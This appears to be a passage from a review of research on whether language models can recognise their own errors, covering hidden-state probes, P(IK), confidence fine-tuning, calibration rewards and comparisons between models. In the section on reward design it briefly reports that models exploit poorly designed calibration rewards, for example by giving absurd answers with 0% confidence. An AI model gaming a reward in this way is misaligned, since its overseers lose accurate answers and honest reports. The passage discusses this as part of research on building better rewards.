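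A model that gets a question wrong in all 1,000 attempts may therefore still contain information that identifies the right answer. Sampling shows which answers the model is likely to write, while the probe shows how its activity differs when it is given the right answer, but someone has to supply that answer first. When the probe could choose only among the sampled answers, accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%, although at least one sample was right on 44% of questions. Adding the right answer whenever it was missing from the samples raised accuracy to 32.0%.

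The evidence is weaker for questions on which a model always gives the same wrong answer. A probe is unlikely to rank the right answer above 50 different wrong ones by luck, but if a model asked for Australia's capital gives only "Sydney", random scores would rank "Canberra" first half the time. Gekhman and colleagues did not report results separately for questions with one wrong answer and questions with many. They also warn that a model can recognise a wrong answer without knowing the right one, which is why they compared answers to the same question.

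### Errors that resemble correct recall

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model's hidden states mainly show whether it is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. A model that has seen "Barack Obama" and "Chicago" together many times may say that Obama was born in Chicago, and this error comes from the same process as a correct answer. Asked where the little-known Brenda Johnston was born, the model has almost nothing to recall and might name a plausible city.

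To separate two kinds of error, researchers had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete 12,293 factual statements. They then blocked information about each statement's subject from reaching the point where the model writes its answer, and measured how much the output probabilities changed. They called an error "associated" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. Llama made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

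They trained separate probes to distinguish each kind of error from correct answers:

| Signal | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probe on the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Answer probability | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

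The last row uses only the number of views of the subject's Wikipedia page. This predicted errors about as well as answer probability did, and nearly as well as the probes on Llama's unassociated errors. A probe that seems to detect errors may therefore mostly be detecting obscure subjects. Associated errors occur mainly with popular subjects. They made up 14% of Llama's answers about the most popular subjects and 1% about the least popular.

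A training experiment had a similar result. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to refuse questions that had produced unassociated errors and to keep answering those it got right. On new questions, it refused 82% of those that had produced unassociated errors, 28% of those that had produced associated errors, and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly. Its refusals therefore did not separate associated errors from correct answers.

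Associated errors resemble correct answers partly because of the sorting rule. An error counted as associated only if it depended on the subject more than the average correct answer did, so it was bound to look like correct recall in that respect. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for their measurements of how information flows from the subject. The probes, however, could have used other features of the hidden state to separate associated errors from correct answers. The best ones scored 0.69 and 0.63, so they found some difference, but not much.

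### Probes on unanimous answers

The 2026 study by Wang comes closest to comparing a consistently right set with a consistently wrong one. Three models each gave one greedy answer to about 6,100 questions from FinQA, which asks for calculations based on company filings. Wang then sampled eight more answers to every question answered wrongly but, to save computation, to only 1,500 of those answered correctly. A greedy answer was unanimous if all eight samples matched it. Of the unanimous answers, 23% were wrong for Qwen3-8B, 15% for Llama 3.1 8B and 19% for Gemma 2 9B.

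Right and wrong answers had to pass the same agreement test, which removes the imbalance in the comparison by Tan and colleagues. The table gives the AUROC for separating unanimous right answers from unanimous wrong ones. The output signals were P(True) and three measures of token probability.

| Signal | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single output signal | 0.615 | 0.550 | 0.624 |
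| Probe read before the answer | 0.727 | 0.699 | 0.715 |
| Probe read during the answer | 0.766 | 0.701 | 0.755 |

With only eight samples, the right answers could still have been slightly more consistent than the wrong ones. But after Wang statistically removed the effect of every other confidence measure, including agreement, the probe's score correlated with correctness at 0.23 to 0.38, so the probe was detecting more than consistency.

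The probe's advantage over the output signals was large when a model had found the right figures but combined them wrongly. On these errors, the probe had an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.74, while all the output signals combined reached at most 0.56. If reviewers could check only a fifth of Qwen's answers, using the probe to choose them would cover 40% of Qwen's unanimous errors, compared with 23% using P(True).

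It is less clear that the probe detects an error in the answer itself. Most of its advantage was present before the model had written anything, when the hidden state can reflect features of the question and the filing but not a slip in a calculation yet to be written out. For Llama, reading the answer added almost nothing. The probe may therefore recognise questions that this model, or any model, tends to get wrong. Its AUROC also fell by 0.07 to 0.16 when it was moved between FinQA and TAT-QA, another set of financial questions. On TAT-QA, each model had only 44 to 74 unanimous errors, too few to establish that the probe was better than the output signals.

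Probes can add little overall and still help detect errors that a model makes consistently. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, found that adding a model's hidden states to the combined information from its outputs raised the AUROC by only about 0.004 on open questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice ones. On FinQA, the probe beat a combination of output signals by 0.02 to 0.08 over all answers, but by 0.11 to 0.16 on unanimous ones. Output signals already catch many of the errors where a model's answers vary, so a probe has less to add there.

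### When confident errors take shape

Ding suggested that the training developers give chat models could make them put more probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, tested this by comparing five models before and after that training on 22,267 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. They counted wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 95%. The models made 10 to 35 times as many of these confident errors after training. Among Mistral 7B's answers at that level of confidence, the share that were wrong rose from 4% to 25%. The chat prompt format explained part of the increase, but when it was removed, the trained versions of three models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the untrained versions.

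When Huang and colleagues sampled ten more answers to each of these questions from the trained models, 68% of the errors recurred unchanged. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 before training and 0.51 afterward.

Huang and colleagues also looked for an early sign of these errors with the logit lens, which converts the hidden state at each layer into the token the model would write if it stopped there. In Mistral, confident answers appeared only in the last 15% of the layers, whether right or wrong, and both kinds developed similarly until then. The researchers conclude that the model's internal activity gives no early sign of these errors.

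That conclusion is too broad. The logit lens shows which token a layer would predict, whereas a probe can use any information in the hidden state, including information that has no effect on the next token. On FinQA, Wang's probes read the hidden state two-thirds of the way through the network and found a difference between unanimous right and wrong answers. The models and tasks differ, so a probe might fail on the errors that Huang and colleagues studied, but the logit lens can't show whether it would.

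### Conflicting results or different errors?

The studies disagree less about what probes can detect than their titles suggest. The table compares the AUROCs of probes trained and tested on the same kind of question.

| Study | How it selected firm errors | Firm errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Same wrong answer 16 times | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| Cheang and colleagues, Llama | Strong dependence on the subject | 0.58–0.69 | 0.91–0.93 |
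| Wang, FinQA | Same wrong answer 9 times | 0.70–0.77 | 0.72–0.73 |

All three studies found that probes do better than guessing on firm errors, and the two studies of factual recall found that probes do much better on other errors. Wang's last figure is lower partly because it compares unsure wrong answers with unsure right ones, while the other studies used a common pool of right answers. The errors also differ in kind, and a wrong calculation from figures in the prompt may leave different traces from a false association between a person and a city. An error can also be repeatable without depending strongly on the question's subject, for example if a model always gives the most common answer to that type of question.

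*Inside-Out* and Cheang and colleagues used probes to make different comparisons, which may explain why their findings seem to conflict. *Inside-Out* compared several answers to the same question, so the question's difficulty and the subject's popularity stayed constant, and it found right answers hidden in the model's activity. Cheang and colleagues compared answers to different questions, where both factors vary, and found that the activity carried little information about whether an answer was true. A model's activity might differ between "Honolulu" and "Chicago" when it is given them as possible birthplaces for Obama, yet show no sign of error when the model writes "Chicago" on its own.

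The same distinction explains some of the highest scores for probes. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) gave models true and false answers to the same questions. Agreement between repeated answers could not separate the true answers from the false ones, because it measures how unsure a model is about a question, whichever answer is supplied. A probe can separate them, but it is then judging a claim rather than detecting the model's own error. Testing for a confidence gap between consistently right and consistently wrong questions requires comparing answers the model itself gave to different questions, as Cheang and colleagues and Wang did. A probe can also most easily mistake a hard question for a wrong answer in that comparison.

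## Experiments that train models to predict their own accuracy

A probe reads a model's internal activity without changing the model. Researchers can also train the model itself to predict its accuracy, using thousands of questions labelled with how often it answered each one correctly. Ideally, it would learn to recognise questions it gets wrong, including new ones, but it could learn only to judge how consistent its answers are or which subjects it is bad at.

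### P(IK) and its limits

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues trained models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters to predict whether they could answer a question correctly. They sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question at temperature 1 and graded them. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". They added an output to the model for P(IK), the probability that it knows the answer, computed from the question alone, and trained the whole model to match the labels. The ideal P(IK) for a question was therefore the share of sampled answers that were right.

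That share measures success, which is not always the same as knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of asking a model for a composite number between 1 and 100. A model that picked numbers at random would be right about 75% of the time, even if it didn't know which numbers were composite.

On new TriviaQA questions, P(IK) was well calibrated. The table gives the 52-billion-parameter model's AUROC for separating questions it answered correctly in more than half of its attempts from the rest. The version in the last column was trained on the four tasks in the first four rows, so neither version was trained on the school mathematics problems.

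| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Story completion (LAMBADA) | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Training on trivia helped the model rank arithmetic questions, but P(IK) was poorly calibrated on all the other tasks. It was usually too low, and on story completion it was low for nearly every question. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) trained a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters on science exam questions and also found partial transfer to other tasks.

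P(IK) responded sensibly to extra information. When Kadavath and colleagues asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when they put a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question. They also added hints to mathematics problems, including bad hints taken from the model's own failed solutions. P(IK) was lower with the bad hints than with good ones, although the bad hints partly misled the model.

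Kadavath and colleagues tested whether P(IK) reflected more than a question's difficulty by comparing two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, on the TriviaQA questions that only one of them got right. The models had the same design but different training text.

| | 650 questions only A got right | 826 questions only B got right |
|---|---|---|
| A's mean P(IK) | 46% | 41% |
| B's mean P(IK) | 41% | 48% |

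Each model's P(IK), its estimate of the probability that it knows the answer, was 5 to 7 points higher on the questions that it alone got right, a small difference in the right direction. Each model was also trained to predict the other's successes. Model B predicted its own successes better than Model A predicted them (an AUROC of 0.87 against 0.85), but both predicted A's successes equally well (0.86). Xiao and colleagues later found little sign that newer models predict their own successes better than another model can.

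These experiments do not show how P(IK) behaves when a model repeats the same wrong answer. The ideal P(IK) is zero whether the model gives one wrong answer 30 times or 30 different wrong answers, and the published scores combine the two cases.

### Measuring accuracy and consistency separately

Yax and colleagues (2026) tested which of the two a trained model follows. They used ten small open models, including versions of Qwen, Llama and Mistral. Their five multiple-choice datasets were the medical collection MedMCQA and versions with four and ten options of both MMLU-Pro and a set of arithmetic problems they generated themselves.

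The training questions left out whole topics. Models trained on medical questions, for instance, faced ophthalmology, physiology and skin questions only in the test. The arithmetic test consisted of multiplications by a single digit. The arithmetic training set included additions and subtractions of the same size and multiplications with larger numbers, so the arithmetic test was much closer to its training set than the medical test was.

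The researchers did not need to sample answers, because they could read the probability of each option directly. They define a model's accuracy on a question as the probability it gives to the right option. As a formula, output consistency is

1 − *H* / log *M*,

where *H* is the entropy of the probabilities and *M* the number of options. Suppose a model gives the first of four options a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01. The entropy is 0.168 and log 4 is 1.386, so the consistency is 1 − 0.168/1.386, or 0.88. If the first option is wrong and the second is right, the accuracy is 0.01. The table shows how the two measures can come apart.

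| Probability of the right option | Probabilities of the wrong options | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.49, 0.49, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.43 |
| 0.01 | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.88 |

A predictor that tracks accuracy should give the last two rows almost no confidence, while one that tracks consistency should give the last row the same confidence as the first.

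Before training, the researchers asked each model to write its chance of being right as a percentage. They then added a probe at the end of the network and a small set of extra weights inside the model, and trained both to predict accuracy from the question and its options. They repeated the training five times for each combination of model and dataset. The trained copies could no longer answer questions, so they were predicting the original model's accuracy.

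### What the trained models learned

The correlation between confidence and accuracy on the test topics rose from 0.04, measured with written percentages, to 0.73, measured with a probe. The first figure is a weak baseline because of this difference in method. Output consistency would have been a better comparison, since anyone who can read a model's probabilities can compute it without any training.

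On the medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). Confidence was high on questions the model nearly always got right, lower on questions with middling accuracy, and higher again where accuracy was close to zero. The model therefore greatly overestimated its accuracy on many questions where it reliably chose a wrong option. It also never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level expected from guessing, although its true accuracy was lower on many questions.

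One would expect both features from a predictor that could use only consistency. It would do best to predict the average accuracy of all questions with a given consistency. When a model spreads its probability evenly over four options, its accuracy is exactly 25%. When it is very consistent, it is usually right, so the prediction should rise with consistency and never fall below 25%. If 80% of a model's most consistent answers were right, the best prediction for all of them would be about 80%, including the 20% that were wrong. The confidence gap between right and wrong answers with the same consistency would then be zero.

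On arithmetic, by contrast, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). Averaged over all ten models, the correlation with accuracy was 0.12 lower than the correlation with consistency on MMLU-Pro and medical questions, but 0.27 higher on arithmetic.

Yax and colleagues tested every trained model on all five datasets to see whether closeness to the training data explained this. Models trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on the other subjects. Models trained on the other subjects tracked consistency everywhere, even on arithmetic. So models tracked accuracy on arithmetic questions only if they had trained on similar ones.

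The researchers then used another program to measure how far in meaning each of 38,581 test questions was from its 100 most similar training questions. The farther away a question was, the more closely trained confidence matched consistency instead of accuracy. The correlation was 0.49, so distance accounted for about a quarter of the variation. Arithmetic complicates this result because it is the only subject with test questions very close to the training set, and it is also unusually regular, with difficulty depending largely on the operation and the number of digits. Holding out medical topics at several distances from the training topics would separate the effect of distance from the effect of arithmetic's regularity.

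The models first learned to follow consistency, whose correlation with trained confidence peaked early in training and then stayed about the same. On MMLU-Pro and medical questions, the models later learned their accuracy on the training questions almost perfectly, but they continued to follow consistency on the test topics. Longer training therefore taught them their accuracy on particular questions without improving their judgement of new ones. On arithmetic, their confidence began to follow accuracy more closely than consistency almost immediately, for both training and test questions.

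A probe at the end of the network may pick up consistency easily because the model is about to compute its answer there. Yax and colleagues repeated all the training with the probe halfway through the network. The average correlation between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.55, but on medical questions confidence still followed consistency (0.88) more closely than accuracy (0.76). On arithmetic, where confidence had followed accuracy more closely, the difference almost disappeared. Confidence can thus follow consistency without a probe on the final layers, but following accuracy seems to need something that only the later layers provide.

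Yax and colleagues compare the two signals to first-person and third-person knowledge. With first-person knowledge, the model uses a property of its own state, which is available for any question. With third-person knowledge, it learns how often it is right in a subject, much as an outside observer could. That record is of little use in other subjects, just as knowing someone's taste in films may not reveal what food they like.

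### Can a model detect an error it is sure of?

Yax and colleagues suggest that a model may be unable to detect the errors it makes very consistently. A model learns from text that contains falsehoods, has no direct access to the truth, and may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, so its consistency is the best guide it has to whether an answer is correct. They point out that human confidence also follows consistency more closely than accuracy.

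They also argue that limited storage makes perfect self-knowledge doubtful. If a system has *n* bits of storage and uses *m* of them for knowledge, the remaining *n* − *m* bits would have to describe the limits of everything stored, including the description itself. A much cruder description could still be useful. For example, a model that stored only the fact that it often gets ophthalmology questions wrong could lower its confidence in some of its consistent errors.

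The published correlations also don't rule out that trained confidence contained information besides consistency. If it contained none on the medical questions, its correlation with accuracy should be about 0.94 times the correlation between consistency and accuracy. The observed 0.81 would then require consistency and accuracy to correlate at about 0.86. Yax and colleagues do not report that correlation, but if it was below 0.86, trained confidence contained some additional information about which answers were right. Comparing confidence on right and wrong answers with the same consistency would settle this directly.

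Wang's probes could partly separate unanimous right answers from unanimous wrong ones, but they did worse on a different set of financial questions. This fits the idea that knowledge of accuracy is mostly specific to the type of question. The evidence therefore suggests that consistent errors leave some trace, but that training rarely produces a general ability to recognise them. In Wang's study, unanimous wrong answers made up 5% of all Llama's answers and 19% of Qwen's.

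Yax and colleagues tested small models with compressed weights, which answered multiple-choice questions without writing out any reasoning. Larger models may have more knowledge to use. Reasoning could let a model check an answer before judging it, but it could also make the problem worse, since Althoubi found that it makes a model's remaining errors more repetitive. Each question also had its options in only one order, so some errors that look firm may instead reflect a preference for a letter. Averaging each option's probability over several orders would remove most of these false cases.

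### Choosing what the model should learn to predict

Training can teach a model to report low confidence in errors it makes consistently only if the training target marks those answers as wrong. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) used as its target the share of sampled answers that matched the most common one, whether or not that answer was right. A model that always answered "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital would have a target of 100%. Such training may help a model warn users about errors that vary between samples, but it teaches the model to be fully confident in errors it repeats every time.

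*KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025) also rewarded agreement. Two models invented tasks and judged eight times whether they could do each one, and the reward was the share of judgements that matched the majority. A model that misjudged a task all eight times would therefore get the highest reward. Kale and Dhami also had to filter out tasks that were too simple or too complicated, because the models had begun to produce such tasks, on which agreement was easy. The main measure, the consistency of a model's judgements about tasks it had invented, rose from 34% to 43% for Llama 3.1 8B. The other test used answerable and unanswerable questions, so neither test compared questions the model gets right with those it gets wrong.

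A target based on accuracy marks firm errors correctly, but a model may only be able to learn it by memorising. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, tested this with models that reason before answering open questions, which avoids two of the limits of the experiment by Yax and colleagues. They trained a probe on TriviaQA to predict whether an answer was right. They then had the model answer many questions, replaced each stated confidence with the probe's score, and trained a related model on the edited text. In one example, Qwen3-14B named York as the UK's first European City of Culture with 85% confidence. The right answer was Glasgow, and the probe lowered the confidence to 66%.

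After this training, stated confidence was much better calibrated. The usual measure is expected calibration error, the average difference between confidence and accuracy when answers are grouped by confidence. For Qwen3-14B, this error fell from 0.18 to 0.02 on TriviaQA and from 0.54 to 0.11 on other question datasets.

Xi and colleagues also tried training on the share of sampled answers that were right, the same kind of target as for P(IK). This share estimated the model's accuracy on the training questions better than the probe's score did, but training on it produced a less well calibrated model. They attribute this to variation in accuracy that the model's internal activity does not reflect, which a model can only memorise. This matches Yax and colleagues' finding that, on MMLU-Pro and medical questions, models learned to predict their accuracy on the training questions but not on new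 topics.

The probe's scores mainly separated questions the model could answer from those it could not. When the model gave several answers to the same question, the scores were no better at identifying the correct ones than how often the model gave each answer. Xi and colleagues report one AUROC for all answers pooled and another for questions that received both right and wrong answers. The first combines errors the model makes consistently with its other errors, and the second excludes every question the model always gets wrong.

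### Rewarding honest confidence

Other methods use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) rewards a model for both its answer and its stated confidence:

reward = *y* − (*q* − *y*)²,

where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate probabilities. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, the average reward is highest when *q* equals *p*, and it is then *p*². A model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right. For a wrong answer, the reward is −0.90 at 95% confidence but only −0.0025 at 5%.

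This reward encourages a model to state low confidence in "Sydney", even if it never gives another answer. *ConfTuner* (2025) trains the confidence tokens directly and similarly proves that the ideal model states the value closest to its true chance of being right. *RL-ARC* (2026) also rewards accurate confidence statements made during the reasoning. But a proof about the ideal prediction does not show that a model can make it on a new question. Yax and colleagues trained their models directly to predict accuracy, but on unfamiliar subjects the predictions still tracked how consistent the models' answers were.

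A badly chosen reward can also make the answers worse. If the reward depended only on the squared term, a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that models exploit poorly designed rewards and lose accuracy mainly on harder questions. Those are probably also the questions on which researchers most want to measure confidence.

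*CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains models to answer from retrieved documents or say "I don't know". It penalises wrong answers more heavily when the average probability of their tokens is high. The reward for abstaining depends on the results of the model's other attempts at the same question. With the default settings, if a model abstains once and gives seven wrong answers, the abstention receives a reward of about +0.5, while a wrong answer with an average token probability of 95% receives −1.45. The model therefore learns to abstain more often on questions it usually gets wrong.

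However, this can fail on the errors a model makes most consistently, because training only compares rewards within a group of attempts. If all eight attempts are just the word "Sydney", there is no abstention to reward, and every attempt gets the same penalty because its token probability is the same. The model would learn nothing from that question. The reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards* avoids this as long as stated confidence varies between attempts, because "Sydney" with 70% confidence scores better than "Sydney" with 95%.

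Zhang and colleagues report that calibration error fell by 31% on average across two models and three sets of questions. They measured it only on questions the models answered, so the models may have improved partly by abstaining on more hard questions. Removing the confidence penalty lowered the accuracy of Llama 3 8B's answers from 68.7% to 67.3%.

### Tests on new facts

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, present what looks like the best evidence for a general ability. They asked each model a TriviaQA question and, in a separate conversation, whether it knew the answer. They then made many copies of the model with small random changes to its weights, scored each copy, and adjusted the model towards the changes that scored best. A copy got two points for saying "Yes" and answering correctly, none for saying "Yes" and answering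 wrongly, and one for saying "No", whether or not its answer was right. Copies gained nothing by failing on purpose, because a wrong answer never scored more than a right one.

Discrimination was measured by how much more often a model said "Yes" to questions it answered correctly than to those it got wrong, converted to standard deviations as with *d*′. Five open models scored between 0.04 and 0.64 before training and between 0.89 and 1.02 afterwards. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.94 and 0.95 without the training. The three Qwen models had an AUROC of about 0.75 after training.

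To check that the models were not just recognising familiar subjects, Park and colleagues first taught Qwen2.5 1.5B facts about invented events, using half of the questions in FictionalQA. They then used only TriviaQA questions to train it to judge whether it knew an answer. Its discrimination on the fictional questions rose from 0.20 to 0.65.

This is good evidence that training can transfer to new knowledge, but the model could have learned only to judge how consistent its own answers are. It would probably give steady answers about invented events it had studied and varying answers about the others, so judging consistency would improve its discrimination on both TriviaQA and FictionalQA. A harder test would be to teach a model some false answers as thoroughly as true ones, and then see whether it says "Yes" equally often to both.

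### The nearest thing to a direct test

Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, comes closest to training a model on the questions it answers reliably and those it consistently gets wrong. Gemma 3 4B answered 2,000 TriviaQA questions ten times each. It got 48% right every time, 36% wrong every time, and 15% right only some of the time. Cacioli turned the number of right answers into a confidence target, from 5% for none to 95% for ten, and trained the model to state that confidence after its answer.

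Cacioli's preregistered plan, which trained only on questions where the model's most common answer was right, failed because nearly all the targets were high. The model learned to state high confidence everywhere, and AUROC on new questions fell from 0.55 to 0.51. When Cacioli put the other questions back, AUROC rose to 0.77, while a control with the targets shuffled between questions stayed at 0.50. Leaving out questions the model consistently gets wrong can therefore remove the examples from which it could learn to state low confidence.

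The successful version stated either 5% or 95% confidence on almost every new question. It was right on 77% of the questions where it stated 95% and 22% of those where it stated 5%. Mean confidence calculated from these figures was about 75% on right answers and 26% on wrong ones, a gap of 49 points. Before training, the model stated near-maximum confidence on 98% of the questions.

The gap is large, but it comes from a change Cacioli made after seeing the first result, and the model's accuracy fell from 57% to 50%. On MMLU, which was not part of the training, AUROC was only 0.62. Cacioli calls the training target "self-consistency", but it is calculated by counting right answers, which requires an answer key. The reported AUROC of 0.999 therefore doesn't show that agreement among a model's answers can detect errors.

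The study also does not separate repeated errors from scattered ones. The model still gave 95% confidence to about 23% of its wrong answers. If most of those were repeated errors, the training mainly taught the model to notice when its answers vary. Grouping the ten wrong answers by meaning would show whether this happened. Cacioli would only need to sample the held-out questions in the same way to calculate a separate gap for each kind of error.

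## Comparisons between models: self-knowledge or a sense of which questions are hard

A model could be less confident on the questions it consistently gets wrong just because those questions look hard. Park and colleagues point out that the same problem affects studies of people, who may report low confidence whenever a question looks hard, regardless of what they know.

Several confidence signals correlate with difficulty. Bao and colleagues measured difficulty as the share of other models that failed each mathematics problem, and used only problems that the model itself had solved. The correlation was 0.54 for solution length, 0.49 for disagreement between answers to reworded versions of the problem, and 0.44 for semantic entropy. A model that solved a hard problem once may fail it the next time, so these correlations could partly reflect the model's own chances of success. They could also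 reflect general difficulty, which any model could estimate.

### Questions that only one model gets right

Comparing two models can separate these explanations. Suppose that model A always answers one group of questions correctly and model B always gets them wrong, while the reverse is true of another group. Call these groups A's questions and B's questions. The pair's self-knowledge can be measured as

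*S* = ½[(A's confidence on A's questions − A's confidence on B's questions) + (B's confidence on B's questions − B's confidence on A's questions)].

If A's questions just look easier, both models might be 70% confident on them and 60% confident on B's questions. A researcher who tested only A would find a ten-point gap and could mistake it for self-knowledge. But B's gap would be minus ten points, so *S* would be zero. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models on questions that only one of them got right, and their results give an *S* of 6 points.

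Shared difficulty cancels out only if it affects both models' confidence equally. If A's confidence fell from 80% to 60% and B's from 70% to 60%, *S* would be 5 points even if neither model had any self-knowledge. Ranking the questions by each model's confidence and comparing the ranks avoids this problem when both models put the questions in the same order.

A model could also do well on this test by using its track record, such as high accuracy in history and low accuracy in chemistry. An observer with the same record could make the same predictions, so researchers often train a second model on the first model's results and check whether the first still predicts its own results more accurately.

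Different models seem to find mostly the same subjects hard. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured the accuracy of 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, on each subject in MMLU. Only about 4% of the reliable variation between subjects was specific to a model. A model's accuracy by subject correlated at 0.83 with the average accuracy of the other models. When the model was shown the questions, its accuracy correlated at 0.43 with its predictions for itself and at 0.40 with its predictions for "capable AI agents in general". Any substantial self-knowledge would therefore have to be about individual questions.

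### Predicting another model's answers

Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B to predict which MMLU questions each of them would answer correctly. Each predictor learned from about 10,000 graded answers and was tested on about 3,500 others. One version had only the question as input, and the other also had the answer. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Predictor | Qwen's success, answer hidden | Llama's success, answer hidden | Qwen's success, answer shown | Llama's success, answer shown |
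|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.753 | 0.838 | 0.875 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.747 | 0.784 | 0.788 |

With the answer hidden, Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. Xiao and colleagues cite these figures as evidence that models have little private information. But Llama answered 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been about as accurate as either model's predictions. AUROC is more informative because a constant prediction scores only 0.5.

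Qwen predicted both models' success better than Llama did, as measured by AUROC. Its lead was 0.031 when predicting its own success and 0.006 when predicting Llama's. A predictor that was just better in general should lead by a similar amount in both cases, so the difference of 0.025 could reflect self-knowledge. Divided between the two models, that is an advantage of about 0.01 each. Kadavath and colleagues' figures give the same result, but a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

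Even this hint disappeared when the models were shown the answer. Qwen then predicted Llama's success better than its own, and much better than Llama itself did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, which helps it recognise Llama's mistakes. When Qwen judges its own wrong answer, it often lacks the fact it needs to notice the mistake. This matters especially for self-consistent errors, because a model that would give the same wrong answer again is unlikely to reject it when asked to check.

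Training might have hidden some self-knowledge that the models already had, so Xiao and colleagues also tested five smaller models without training them. Each model predicted the success of all five, including itself. Qwen3-8B predicted every model's success better than the other four did, but it predicted its own least well, with an AUROC of 0.79. Gemma 3 4B also predicted its own success least well, with an AUROC of 0.59. These scores partly reflect how good each predictor is and how predictable each model is. After adjusting for both, the average AUROC for self-prediction was 0.007 lower than expected.

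Qwen3-8B predicted its own success better after training on the records of eight models (AUROC 0.867) than after training on its own record (0.835). The eight-model version had eight times as many examples, so this comparison doesn't separate self-knowledge from shared patterns. However, in a version trained on questions and chosen options, removing the name of the model to be predicted lowered the AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847, so most of what the predictor had learned applied to any of the models.

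### Probes on questions where models disagree

Ashuach and colleagues argue that tests like these can miss private knowledge because models succeed and fail on mostly the same questions. They compared Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on three sets of factual questions (TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Mintaka) and two sets of mathematics problems (MATH and GSM1K). Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems. A signal that perfectly predicted whether Llama would succeed would therefore also be correct about Qwen on about 80% of the factual questions, even if it contained no information specific to Qwen.

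For each target model, they trained one probe on the model's own hidden states and others on the hidden states of different models. Every probe used the hidden states at the end of the question, before any answer, to predict whether the target model would answer correctly. On the full collections, a model's own probe had no consistent advantage. On factual questions, its AUROC minus that of the best outside probe ranged from −0.012 to +0.021. Only Gemma's own probe was clearly ahead, and Gemma's hidden states were usually also the best for predicting whether the other models would answer correctly, so its advantage may just reflect better representations of the questions.

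The researchers then tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. They did not retrain the probes on these questions, because the two models' results are exact opposites there. A probe trained on Llama's hidden states could have learned to predict Qwen's successes using only Llama's information about its own failures. Training on all the questions prevents this.

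On the factual questions where models disagreed, each model's own probe beat the outside probes in all nine combinations of model and collection. The average improvement was about 5% of the distance between the outside probe's AUROC and a perfect score:

improvement = (own AUROC − outside AUROC) / (1 − outside AUROC).

The effect is small. In an analysis that added the larger Qwen3-32B as another outside model, Gemma's own probe was ahead by 0.034 on TriviaQA, or 6.8% of the distance from the outside probe's AUROC to a perfect 1.0. These figures imply that the outside probe's AUROC was about 0.50 and Gemma's own about 0.53. The same calculation gives the models' own probes AUROCs of roughly 0.50 to 0.57 across all nine combinations, or about 0.53 to 0.59 when using each probe's best layer instead of the average over layers. The private information is therefore detectable, but it would rarely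 help a user decide which of two models to believe.

Questions on which models disagree may also be unusually hard to predict. Ashuach and colleagues reply that this should affect all probes equally, whereas the outside probes lost more accuracy than the models' own. But the outside probes could also lose more because signs that Llama will succeed help to predict Qwen's success on most questions, yet predict the wrong result wherever the two models disagree. Those signs would have to be specific to Llama to mislead the probe, so the result is still evidence that at least one of the models has private information.

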